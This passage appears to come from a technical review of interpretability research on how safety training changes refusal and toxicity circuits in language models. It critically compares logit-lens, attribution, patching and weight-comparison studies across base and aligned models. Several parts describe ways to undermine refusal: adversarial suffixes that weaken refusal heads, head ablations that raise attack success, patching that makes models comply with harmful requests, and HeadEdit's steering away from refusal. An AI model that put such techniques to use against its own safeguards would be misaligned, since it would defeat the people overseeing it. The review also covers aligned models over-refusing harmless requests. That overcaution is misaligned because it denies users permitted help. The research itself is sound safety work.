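Two 2026 studies include base models, which makes them more useful for judging what safety training adds. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Llama, Qwen and Gemma models count letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing.

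Simple classifiers could nevertheless predict the correct count from the models' internal states. At the last token of the word, they were more than 80% accurate in most layers, and they could find the correct count even when the model answered wrongly. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. So some of the information seems never to reach the position where the late layers could suppress it.

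Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, almost all of the late widening.

The researchers describe this as suppression of the correct answer, but a rise in the wrong answer would also widen the gap. They computed the gap only on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. Base Qwen answered "1" to nearly everything, and its late layers may simply have been promoting that default.

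Datta and colleagues found very similar late-layer patterns in the base and instruction-tuned versions. If they had tested only the instruction-tuned models, they could easily have attributed the effect to post-training, even though it was already present after pretraining.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied prompts in which every example has the same label. Base models were given eight short descriptions, each labelled "cat", and then had to label a description of a dog. In a control, the examples had a balanced mix of "cat" and "dog" labels. The table shows how often the logit lens scored "dog" above "cat" in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B.

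| Example labels | Layers 9 to 11 | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| All "cat" | about 100% | 0% by layer 14 |
| Balanced | about 100% | 49% |

Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in the middle layers and then overrides it. But accuracy also halved with balanced labels, so misleading labels account for only about half of the fall. The middle-layer figure is uncertain too, because every scored description was of a dog. If the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the input, it would score 100% even if the model had not identified the animal. The balanced condition can't rule this out because it also used dog descriptions. Applying the lens to cat descriptions at the same layers would test for this bias.

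Activation patching partly supports locating the effect in the late layers. Liu copied attention outputs from the balanced condition into the misleading one. Copying the outputs of layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 together restored 89% of the lost probability of "dog". Layer 14 restored the most of any single layer, but only 6.7%. Layers 7, 9 and 10 come before the fall in the lens readings, so the late layers don't seem to produce the whole effect. In Pythia-1B, another 16-layer base model, copying just layers 7, 10 and 11 restored 98%, and layer 7 alone restored 48%.

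### Reused machinery or generic calibration

If a harmful word's logit does fall in an aligned model's late layers, the older findings suggest two explanations. Safety training could reuse suppression machinery from pretraining, for example by training earlier layers to produce a state that activates existing suppression neurons more strongly when a request is harmful. The late layers would then suppress the harmful word, although safety training might hardly have changed their weights. Alternatively, the fall could be generic calibration, which lowers the logit of any word the middle layers favour too strongly, whether or not the word is harmful.

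Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing the base and aligned models on harmful and harmless requests, provided they track comparable words. The words should have similar logits in the middle layers, because a higher logit has more room to drop. They should also match on whether they appear in the prompt, because copy suppression lowers the logits of predicted words that already appear there. To test a third possibility, that training created new suppression in the late weights, researchers also need to run the aligned model's middle-layer states through the base model's late layers.

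| Explanation | Late fall of harmful words, compared with the base model and harmless words | Base model's late layers given the aligned model's states |
|---|---|---|
| Generic calibration | About the same | The usual fall |
| Existing machinery reused | Larger in the aligned model | The larger fall appears |
| New late suppression | Larger in the aligned model | The larger fall doesn't appear |

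Both models need to be tested on harmless requests because post-training may alter calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning should often produce well-calibrated models, but that there is no theoretical reason to expect this after DPO or reinforcement learning. Post-training could therefore change how an aligned model's late layers adjust its confidence on every topic, including cooking and geography.

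## Direct logit attribution: which components write the refusal

Direct logit attribution splits a token's final score into the amounts that each attention head and MLP contributed. Unlike the logit lens, it can show which component raised or lowered the score. Kniazev and Fijalkow (*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, 2026) credit the method to Elhage and colleagues (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

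### Splitting a logit difference

The final state h_L is the starting vector h_0 plus everything that the heads and MLPs added. In Llama and Qwen, the final normalisation divides this state by its root mean square, s, and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. Write w_Sorry and w_Sure for the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix W_U, with those learned weights already multiplied in, and d for w_Sorry − w_Sure. The gap between the two logits is then

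logit(Sorry) − logit(Sure) = d · h_L / s
= (d · h_0 + Σ d · head + Σ d · MLP) / s

with one term for each head and each MLP in the network. A term is that component's direct contribution to the gap, and a positive one means that the component pushed towards "Sorry". The terms add up exactly as long as they all use the same s, the value from the actual run.

A component can contribute positively to the gap by raising "Sorry" or by lowering "Sure". To find out which, a researcher can attribute the logit of "Sure" on its own, replacing d with w_Sure minus the average row of W_U. A negative term then means the component suppressed "Sure".

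*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that retrained Llama-2's output matrix) used a similar reference point to check whether certain heads copy words. It compared each head's contribution to a token's logit with its contributions to the logits of 512 random tokens, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. The same measurement on hazardous words, in the late layers of a base model and its aligned version, would test directly for late suppression, but recent studies of refusal have measured other things.

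### A late score for an early decision

Suppose that a head in layer 12 of a 32-layer model adds a vector to the residual stream when the request is harmful. W_U maps this vector to only small changes in the logits, so the head's direct contribution to the gap is +0.5. An MLP in layer 28 contributes +4.5 when the vector is present and nothing when it is absent. The rest of the network contributes −2. The gap is therefore 3, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 if "Sure" is the only alternative.

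| Component | Direct contribution | Fall in the gap if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head in layer 12 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| MLP in layer 28 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Removing the head also removes the MLP's direct contribution, even though that contribution is nine times the head's. The logit gap therefore falls by 5.0 to −2, and the probability of "Sorry" falls to 0.12.

Direct logit attribution measures only how a component's output affects the logits through the unembedding matrix W_U. A component near the output has to affect the next token mostly this way, since few layers remain to transform what it writes. An early component can also act through later ones. Attribution therefore favours late components even when an early one determines the outcome.

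This also affects comparisons between base and aligned models. Suppose the base model's head writes half as strongly, contributing 0.25, and the MLP responds in proportion, contributing 2.25. Safety training then doubles the head's output. The gap grows by 2.5, and attribution assigns 2.25 of that growth, or 90%, to the MLP, even though training did not change the MLP's weights.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found a case of late amplification in an 8-layer model that they trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. Some neurons in its last MLP respond when only one digit can still go in a particular cell, and they strongly promote that digit. But the state entering the MLP already favours the correct digit, so the earlier layers have largely computed the answer.

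### Repair, erasure and the frozen scale

Attribution can also overstate the effect of removing a component. If a head adds 2 to the logit gap, but later components add back 1.5 when it is removed, the gap falls by only 0.5. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues observed it in GPT-2 Small, where copy suppression explained part of it.

Erasure can also look like late suppression of a compliant answer. Suppose a head in layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Sure" on every request, as a by-product of some other task, and a head in layer 25 removes it. The net effect is zero, but the late head gets a score of −3 for "Sure". Lad and colleagues propose that the last layers of pretrained models remove features that are no longer needed, so such scores could be common without any safety training. Running the base model on the same text would reveal any that were there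 before safety training.

A third problem is that every term uses the same s, which depends on the output of every component. The entropy neuron that Gurnee and colleagues describe in GPT-2 Medium has a direct contribution close to zero, even though it can shrink every logit gap by increasing the norm of the state.

Recomputing the normalisation after each component avoids this but distorts the scores in another way. If the state already favours refusal, an MLP that increases the state's norm by adding a vector unrelated to refusal gets a negative score for refusal, because the normalisation then shrinks the existing refusal component.

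### Scoring tokens or scoring a direction

Researchers can also replace d, which is defined by a pair of tokens, with the refusal direction inside the model and measure how far each component's output points along it. This can identify a middle-layer head that writes refusal information that W_U doesn't yet map to refusal tokens. However, researchers can no longer tell from the score which words become more or less likely, and the direction may partly represent something else, such as the harmfulness of the request.

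Arditi and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to study adversarial suffixes, strings of text that get a chat model to comply with a harmful request. They found that certain attention heads write along the refusal direction, and that a suffix weakens their output in that direction by shifting their attention away from the request.

Later studies used different targets. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) scored components by their effect on refusal tokens relative to compliance tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) scored heads by the logits of the answer letters A to D. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a trained probe for refusal, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used refusal directions. Chen and colleagues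 relied mainly on activation patching, which measures a head's total effect on the output, including its effect through later layers.

| Study | What the score measures | Intervention used as a check | What the intervention changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Logits | Swapping attention outputs, restoring MLP outputs | Token scores and whole answers |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | Logits | Removing heads | Probabilities of the first token |
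| Yin and colleagues | A probe | Removing or weakening heads | Probe score and share of harmful answers |
| Son and colleagues | A direction | Removing heads and MLPs | Position along the same direction |
| Chen and colleagues | Logits after patching | Removing heads | Share of sycophantic answers |

None of the scores tracks the logit of a hazardous word on its own.

### Late MLPs and the refusal tokens

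The most extensive comparison of base and aligned models comes from Weng and colleagues, who studied 18 pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens before and after each attention or MLP update, and computed

refusal evidence = log(probability of refusal tokens / probability of compliance tokens)

An update's score is the average change it causes in refusal evidence on harmful requests, minus the average change on harmless ones. This method recomputes the normalisation at each step, so an update can score lower just because it increases the state's norm.

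Post-training raised the MLPs' total score in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, but raised the attention total in only 12. In every post-trained model, the MLPs had a higher total than attention. Post-training also reduced cancellation. For each point that some MLPs added, others took away 0.78 points in the base models and 0.32 in the post-trained models. For attention, the figure fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so attention still took away more than it added.

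The strongest apparent evidence for a late change is that the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive scores in the trained models, compared with 23% in the base models.

The base figure means little, though, because the base models' MLPs gave refusal words positive scores only 1.10 times those for matched sets of control words, compared with 4.20 times in the trained models. If scores that have little to do with refusal were spread evenly over the layers, the last quarter would supply 25%. So the increase to 64% doesn't mean that training moved an existing refusal mechanism towards the output.

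The trained and base models also received different prompts. Weng and colleagues gave the trained models their chat template and measured them just before the answer, but measured the base models at the last token of the input. When they ran six pairs on identical text and measured both models at the same position, the MLPs' scores still rose with training in all six, but their distribution across layers varied from model to model. There is therefore better evidence that training strengthens the MLPs' writing of refusal than that it concentrates this writing near the output.

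Refusal evidence is a ratio, so these scores can't show whether the late MLPs promoted "Sorry" or suppressed "Sure".

### How much of the early effect passes through late MLPs

In the toy example, removing the head while holding the MLP's output at its original value would reduce the gap by 0.5 instead of 5.0, so 90% of the head's effect passes through the MLP. Weng and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on aligned models.

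They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones. At the last position before the answer, they copied the attention outputs of several middle layers from one run into the other, which shifted the refusal evidence. They then repeated the copying while restoring the original outputs of either the MLPs or the attention in a few later layers. To avoid choosing layers that only happened to work, they selected the layers on 50 pairs and tested them on 50 others.

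| Model | Attention layers copied | Later layers restored | Effect removed by restoring MLPs | Effect removed by restoring attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10–17 | 22–23 | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16–19 | 20–23 | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 24–28 | 32–35 | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative number means that restoring the original outputs increased the shift. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the effect passed through a few MLPs in later layers. This matches the toy example, in which differences in middle-layer attention change what later MLPs write. Removing or scoring only the MLPs would not reveal the earlier cause.

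Whole answers changed as well. In the main experiment, on 100 pairs, copying attention outputs from harmful requests raised Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58. Restoring the later MLPs lowered them to 16. In Qwen3-8B, the same two steps raised refusals from 11 to 39, then lowered them to 14.

Getting the models to comply with harmful requests was harder. Copying attention outputs from harmless requests raised the number Gemma complied with from 4 to only 22, and the number Llama complied with from 8 to 10. Other layers or token positions must therefore supply enough information to preserve most refusals.

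The MLPs that Weng and colleagues restored, in layers 22 and 23 of Llama's 32 and layers 20 to 23 of Qwen's 36, come before the last quarter of the network, where the scores are largest. In a further test on the same three models, restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also removed 30% to 84% of the effect, compared with 64% to 87% for the chosen ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the chosen MLPs removed less than 20%. The route from attention to refusal seems to involve many MLPs, and it varies between models.

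### When late heads compete with refusal

Epifantsev and colleagues asked why models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects but often refuse open questions about the same subjects. They used WMDP, a benchmark of questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and looked for attention heads that promote the answer letters.

Their score doesn't measure how much each head adds to the final logits, because they normalised each head's output separately before applying W_U, which removes its size. A head that writes a tiny vector can score as high as one that writes a large vector in the same direction. They also added the four letters' logits without subtracting a reference, so a head that raises every token's logit would score well too. The ablation therefore matters more than the ranking.

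Removing the ten highest-scoring heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lie in roughly layers 24 to 31, lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 on questions that the model usually refused when asked as open questions. The probability of "I", which opens almost all of this model's refusals to open questions, rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of refusal openings did not recover.

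Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that selecting an answer suppresses refusal, but ordinary competition between tokens could produce the same result. The reported probabilities imply that the correct letter's lead over "I" shrank from about 4.6 to 2.6 logits. Removing heads that promote the letters could account for the whole change, even if the logit of "I" stayed the same. The higher probability of "I" may also not signal a refusal, because in a multiple-choice setting "I" could begin "I think the answer is B".

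The late heads, in layers 24 to 31, also can't explain why the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11 on multiple-choice prompts. At that layer, the states on questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open form, but only 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. The cause seems to be the instruction to reply with a single letter. Adding that instruction to multiple-choice prompts cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

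Yin and colleagues also found late heads in reasoning models that oppose refusal. They trained a probe on the last layer's states to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed high while the model reasoned, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The fall was larger in deeper layers. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no fall.

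To find the cause, they passed each head's output through the probe by itself:

score = w · (head's output) + b

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and bias. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. According to Yin and colleagues, removing 3% of the heads can bring the share of successful attacks below 10%.

These heads appear to suppress refusal rather than harmful answers, the opposite of what the late-suppression hypothesis predicts. But the probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests in AdvBench and its examples of ordinary answers from general conversations, so it may have learned to detect harmful subject matter as well as refusal. A high score during reasoning could mean only that the model has detected harmful content.

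The behavioural result is stronger evidence, but Yin and colleagues count any answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, so an ablation that damages the model's ability to write would also reduce successful attacks. They rescaled the outputs to keep the text coherent, which reduces this risk.

In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Weng and colleagues instead found that harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, while the MLPs' refusal scores stayed low and then jumped just before the answer. The two results are compatible, since Yin and colleagues' probe could be detecting a harmfulness signal that lasts through the reasoning, while the token scores rise only when the model is about to use refusal words. The fall at the end also occurs only in poorly aligned models.

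### Refusals caused by a lack of knowledge

A late component might help write refusals in general without having much to do with safety. Son and colleagues tested this by comparing requests that a model should refuse as unsafe with similar requests that it can't answer because they concern something fictional or unverifiable. Each of their 213 sets of four prompts contained one request of each kind and an answerable version of each. They used instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and versions they trained further on both kinds of refusal.

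The direction for each kind of refusal is the average state on the refused prompts minus the average on the answerable ones. The two directions were most similar between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. The models therefore represent much of the difference between refusing and answering before the late layers, in a form that the two kinds of refusal share.

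In the further-trained Llama and Qwen models, the heads that wrote most strongly along the shared direction were in the last fifth of the network. In Gemma, they were between 12% and 60% of the way through. Removing the top five heads reduced movement along the shared direction more than removing random heads did. This is a weak test, because removing heads chosen for writing along a direction should reduce movement along it. The test also doesn't show whether the model would stop refusing without those heads.

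Late MLPs had their largest effect on the part of the knowledge-refusal direction that safety refusals don't share. Removing MLPs in the last tenth of the layers affected this part more on unanswerable requests than on unsafe ones, though the difference was small in Gemma. The study's clearest late-MLP effect therefore concerns the model's reason for saying it can't answer and isn't specific to safety.

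Son and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the shared direction in Llama's last layer. Words such as "sorry" and "regret" rose, and "yes", "sure" and "certainly" fell. This result comes from comparing refused prompts with answerable ones in a single model, so it doesn't show that safety training caused the fall in compliant openings. The same direction also appears when the model refuses because it lacks knowledge. The result also doesn't show a late component lowering the logit of a hazardous word.

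### A base-model comparison from sycophancy

The missing safety experiment could follow Chen and colleagues' study of sycophancy. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong answer. They replaced one attention head's output at the last token with its output from a different version of the prompt, and measured how much of the change in the answer this reversed.

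Heads in layers 0 to 16 carried the user's opinion, while heads in layers 17 to 31 retrieved an answer. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment in the base model with the same questions and closely matched wording, and compared each head's effect in the two models.

| | Early heads, carrying the opinion | Late heads, retrieving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between base and instruct effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
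| Slope of instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |

A slope of 1 means that effects are about the same size in both models. The late heads' effects were almost unchanged, but the ten strongest early heads in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. A researcher who looked only at the instruct model might have attributed the influential late heads to post-training, although nearly all of them were equally influential before it.

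The comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues measured the late heads in a task where they swapped the answers' labels and no user gave an opinion. Their result shows that ordinary answer retrieval stayed the same, but not that the late heads respond to an opinion in the same way. Patching also measures effects that pass through later layers, so the early heads' larger effect could come from those layers responding more strongly to them. The comparison covered only heads, but Weng and colleagues found that MLPs contribute most to refusal.

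A safety version would score every head and MLP in a base model and its aligned version, with separate scores for a hazardous word and a refusal token. If the late components' scores for the hazardous word were similar in the two models (a slope near 1), that would be evidence against new late suppression. If the scores were much more negative in the aligned model, the cause could still be an earlier layer, as in the toy example. Researchers could check each MLP by feeding the same stored state to its base and aligned versions. If both gave the same output, the difference in scores must have come from their inputs.

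## Comparing the weights: toxic directions and the unembedding matrix

Comparing the weights of a base model and its aligned version helps show whether training changed the MLPs that write a refusal or only their input. The most detailed comparisons concern toxic language rather than refusal, and examine models trained with DPO to produce fewer swear words and insults.

### Reading a neuron as a list of words

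An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. Its key vector k determines how strongly the neuron activates when the residual stream is in state x. Its value vector v is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by that activation:

activation m = σ(x · k)

MLP output = Σ m × v, summed over all neurons

Here σ is a nonlinear function that turns negative inputs into values near zero. The gated MLPs of Llama, Gemma and Mistral compute m differently, but their output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

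As with GPT-2's prediction and suppression neurons, multiplying v by W_U shows how the neuron affects each token's logit. Sorting the tokens by this effect shows which ones the neuron promotes when m is positive. The resulting list depends only on the weights, so it stays the same if the neuron stops activating. Like direct logit attribution, this method leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output.

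Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this method to find neurons that promote toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They trained a classifier that recognised toxic comments from the last layer's states with 94% accuracy, then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weights. The top tokens of one vector in layer 19 are mostly swear words, while other vectors promote insults or sexual terms. Of the seven vectors they list as examples, three are in layers 12 and 13 and four are in layers 16 to 19.

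To test whether such a vector affects the output, they subtracted the layer 19 vector from the last layer's state while the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the average score from an automated toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors were still in place. All the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions.

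The toxic neurons activated less strongly because, on prompts that used to produce toxic text, the residual stream had shifted away from their key vectors. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many earlier MLP neurons.

A toy calculation shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose a toxic neuron in layer 19 has a key vector k of length 1, and the state's dot product with k is 2. Its activation is then about 1.95. Suppose also that 4,000 neurons in each of 10 earlier layers are inactive on this prompt. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a small negative activation, say −0.1. If training moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 in the direction of k, the dot product changes by

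10 × 4,000 × (−0.1) × 0.001 = −4

It falls from 2 to −2, and the toxic neuron's activation falls to about −0.05. Because the activations are negative, the value vectors have to move towards k for the state to move away from it. Lee and colleagues observed this reversal in GPT-2, where most value vectors in the layers approaching layer 19 had moved opposite to the shift in the residual stream.

Such changes are compatible with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, which is about 140 times the change to each vector in the toy calculation.

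To check their explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the DPO-trained model. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about the original level. The neurons can therefore still produce toxic text, but this is only weak evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by avoiding them. Amplifying toxic neurons tenfold might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, and the comparison doesn't include the original model with the same change.

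The evidence that earlier layers cause the shift is also correlational, because it is based on the directions in which the weights moved. Restoring the original weights in those layers alone would be a better test.

### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the improvement comes from the toxic neurons. (This team is separate from the Yang-led teams behind *DANGERLENS* and *First Token Matters*.) They trained four models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. Then, in each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else.

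| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Original model with 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

When Yang and colleagues changed only the neurons whose top words were recognisably toxic, the share was 19.7% in GPT-2 and below 2% in the other models. Lower activation of toxic neurons is therefore a minor part of the explanation, especially in the larger models. The results don't rule out the shift in the residual stream that Lee and colleagues describe, because such a shift would also change the input to all the other neurons.

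Yang and colleagues found that DPO had slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction than before, and the rest contributed more. These opposing changes partly cancel, leaving an overall reduction.

A neuron can help to reduce toxicity if its value vector points towards toxicity and its activation falls, or if the vector points away from toxicity and its activation rises. Yang and colleagues set all the helpful neurons in the original models to their average activations after DPO. Toxicity fell below the DPO level in GPT-2 (0.139) and Mistral (0.138), and came close to it in Llama (0.278) and Gemma (0.260). A large fall isn't surprising, however, because they had left out every neuron whose activation changed in the direction that increases toxicity.

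Their other experiment is more informative because it doesn't use any activations from the DPO models. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, raising those whose value vectors pointed away from toxicity and lowering those whose value vectors pointed towards it. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and gave a lower score than DPO in the other three models. It also made the text somewhat worse. In Llama, a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia continuations fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

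### Is this late suppression?

The GPT-2 result doesn't fit the idea of a filter in the last layers. According to Lee and colleagues, changes in earlier layers make the toxic neurons activate less. They also applied the logit lens to 295 prompts on which the original GPT-2 would output a particular swear word. After DPO, the MLP layers promoted the word far less. If the last layers were suppressing the word, its probability would rise as before and then fall in those layers.

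Attribution scores could still make this look like a late change, because the toxic neuron in layer 19 would add less to a swear word's logit than before.

Yang and colleagues' results are more compatible with suppression. Some of the value vectors that point away from toxicity lower the logits of swear words. If DPO increases the positive activation of a neuron with such a vector, the neuron lowers those logits further, which is suppression in the strict sense. Neurons with a positive activation and a value vector pointing away from toxicity made up about 25% of the helpful neurons in Llama, but only 3% in GPT-2. These figures include neurons whose value vectors point only slightly away from toxicity, so many of the neurons counted may hardly affect swear words.

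The reduction also tended to be larger in later layers, while the first ten or so contributed almost nothing. But the toxicity direction came from a classifier trained on the last layer's states. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the pattern, since earlier layers may represent toxicity along other directions. They also copied activations rather than weights, so a late neuron's activation may have changed only because its input from earlier layers changed.

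Other kinds of training may produce a more localised change. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks created "wrappers" in the late layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes more widely because it penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour.

Avoiding toxicity also differs from refusal, because the training pairs taught these models to continue a text with other words rather than to decline a request. The way Lee and colleagues generated the pairs may have influenced the result too. They produced the toxic examples by steering GPT-2 with their toxicity classifier, so training against those examples would naturally move the model away from the direction they then measured.

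### The unembedding matrix before and after training

Lee and colleagues report very small changes to GPT-2's weights, with an average norm difference below 0.00001 everywhere except the unembedding matrix, where it was below 0.001.

Changing a token's row of W_U by Δw changes the token's logit by at most the length of Δw times the length of s, the normalised final state. GPT-2 Medium's states have 1,024 dimensions, so normalisation gives s a length of about √1024 = 32, ignoring the learned weights. If no row moved by more than 0.001, the changes to W_U shifted each logit by at most about 0.032. A shift of that size would change a token's odds by about 3%, far too little to halve the toxicity score.

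This conclusion depends on what "norm difference" means. If it means the difference between the lengths of two vectors, it would be zero for a row that had rotated without changing length.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared the unembedding matrices of released models with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into three:

W_U = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the final state. The matching column of U gives its effect on every token's logit, and the matching singular value in S gives the strength of that effect. Miyashita examined the 30 strongest directions and listed the 20 tokens whose logits each one raises most.

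In Gemma-2-2B, these lists were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions. For every direction, the average cosine similarity between the rows of the listed tokens differed by less than 0.003 between the two versions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lists for several directions contained only punctuation and brackets in the base model but included Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruction-tuned version. Miyashita concludes that post-training restructured Qwen's unembedding matrix but not Gemma's.

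For Gemma, the similarity rules out a large reorganisation of the matrix but not a small targeted edit. Thirty lists of 20 tokens cover at most 600 of the 256,000 in the vocabulary, so an edit to the row for "Sorry", like the rank-one edit in the earlier toy model, could easily go unnoticed.

For Qwen, the apparent restructuring could be partly an artefact of sign flips. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a column of U and its partner in V gives the same matrix. Miyashita's printed code lists only the highest-scoring tokens and doesn't fix the sign. If the sign flipped between the two versions, the list would jump from one end of a direction to the other, for example from brackets to Turkish words, even if the matrix had hardly changed.

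Nearly equal singular values cause another problem. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values fall from 22.88 to 14.31, with an average gap of about 0.5. Consider two directions with singular values of 20 and 19.5, and represent their part of the matrix as

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Direction 2 | 0 | 19.5 |

Changing the two zeros to 0.5 rotates both singular directions by about 32 degrees, which could reorder their word lists. Subtracting one version's matrix from the other's and measuring how much each row changed would avoid both problems.

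Several of Qwen's directions were associated with words that Miyashita judged too offensive to print. These directions appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, but Miyashita found none in Gemma or in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Post-training seems to have left them in Qwen, much as DPO left the toxic vectors in GPT-2.

Their survival is weak evidence about whether the aligned model suppresses the words, because suppression also depends on the final state. Miyashita's method involves no text generation, so it can't measure refusals. The paper also doesn't print the words, so readers can't judge how they relate to harmful requests.

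### When input and output share a matrix

Many small models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final state into logits. If training changed Qwen's matrix, it therefore changed the input to the first layer as well as the readout after the last one.

Such a change also affects how the model reads its input, and its purpose may have nothing to do with the output. A changed row for "bomb", for instance, could help the model recognise the word in a request rather than make it less likely to write it. Models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, allow a cleaner comparison.

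Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with versions trained on maths problems by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They report that each kind of training changed about 98% of the parameters, both in the whole model and in the unembedding matrix. The largest single change in the unembedding matrix was slightly bigger after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on long reasoning. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning works mainly by reshaping the output layer.

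One weight among hundreds of millions is weak evidence for that conclusion. After reinforcement learning, 97.94% of the weights in the unembedding matrix had changed, the same share as in the layers, so the changes weren't concentrated at the output.

The measurements also look doubtful. Bai and colleagues report using a learning rate 50 times smaller for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning, over about the same number of steps, so reinforcement learning should normally have changed the weights much less. Yet the total change differed by less than 2% across the three trained versions. This could happen if they compared all three with a model other than the one that training started from. They also say that 1.44 billion parameters changed, which is about a tenth of a 14-billion-parameter model rather than 98%.

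Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports almost the opposite. Across seven methods, including DPO, training changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights by more than a small tolerance, while supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. Miyashita credits the 5% to 30% range to a 2025 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues.

The changes were spread fairly evenly over the network. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, roughly 70% to 80% of the weights in each layer stayed the same. Balashov also found that adjusting the penalty for diverging from the original model had little effect on how many weights changed. This result does not support Lee and colleagues' suggestion about the penalty, although they were also concerned with where the changes fall.

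If weight changes are typically spread evenly across layers, training doesn't act only on the last ones. But counting the changed weights doesn't show which of them matter to refusal, and Bai and colleagues studied models trained to do maths.

### Changing refusals through a frozen matrix

A model's refusals can change without any change to the unembedding matrix. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, demonstrated this with aligned models that refuse too many harmless requests. Their method has four steps:

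1. For each harmless request, collect one answer that refuses it and one that helps.
2. Record the normalised final states while the model processes each answer, and subtract one from the other.
3. Find up to eight directions that capture most of the variation in these differences. These directions form the columns of a matrix V.
4. When the model is about to write its first token, weaken or reverse the part of its final state h that lies along these directions, then apply the original W_U.

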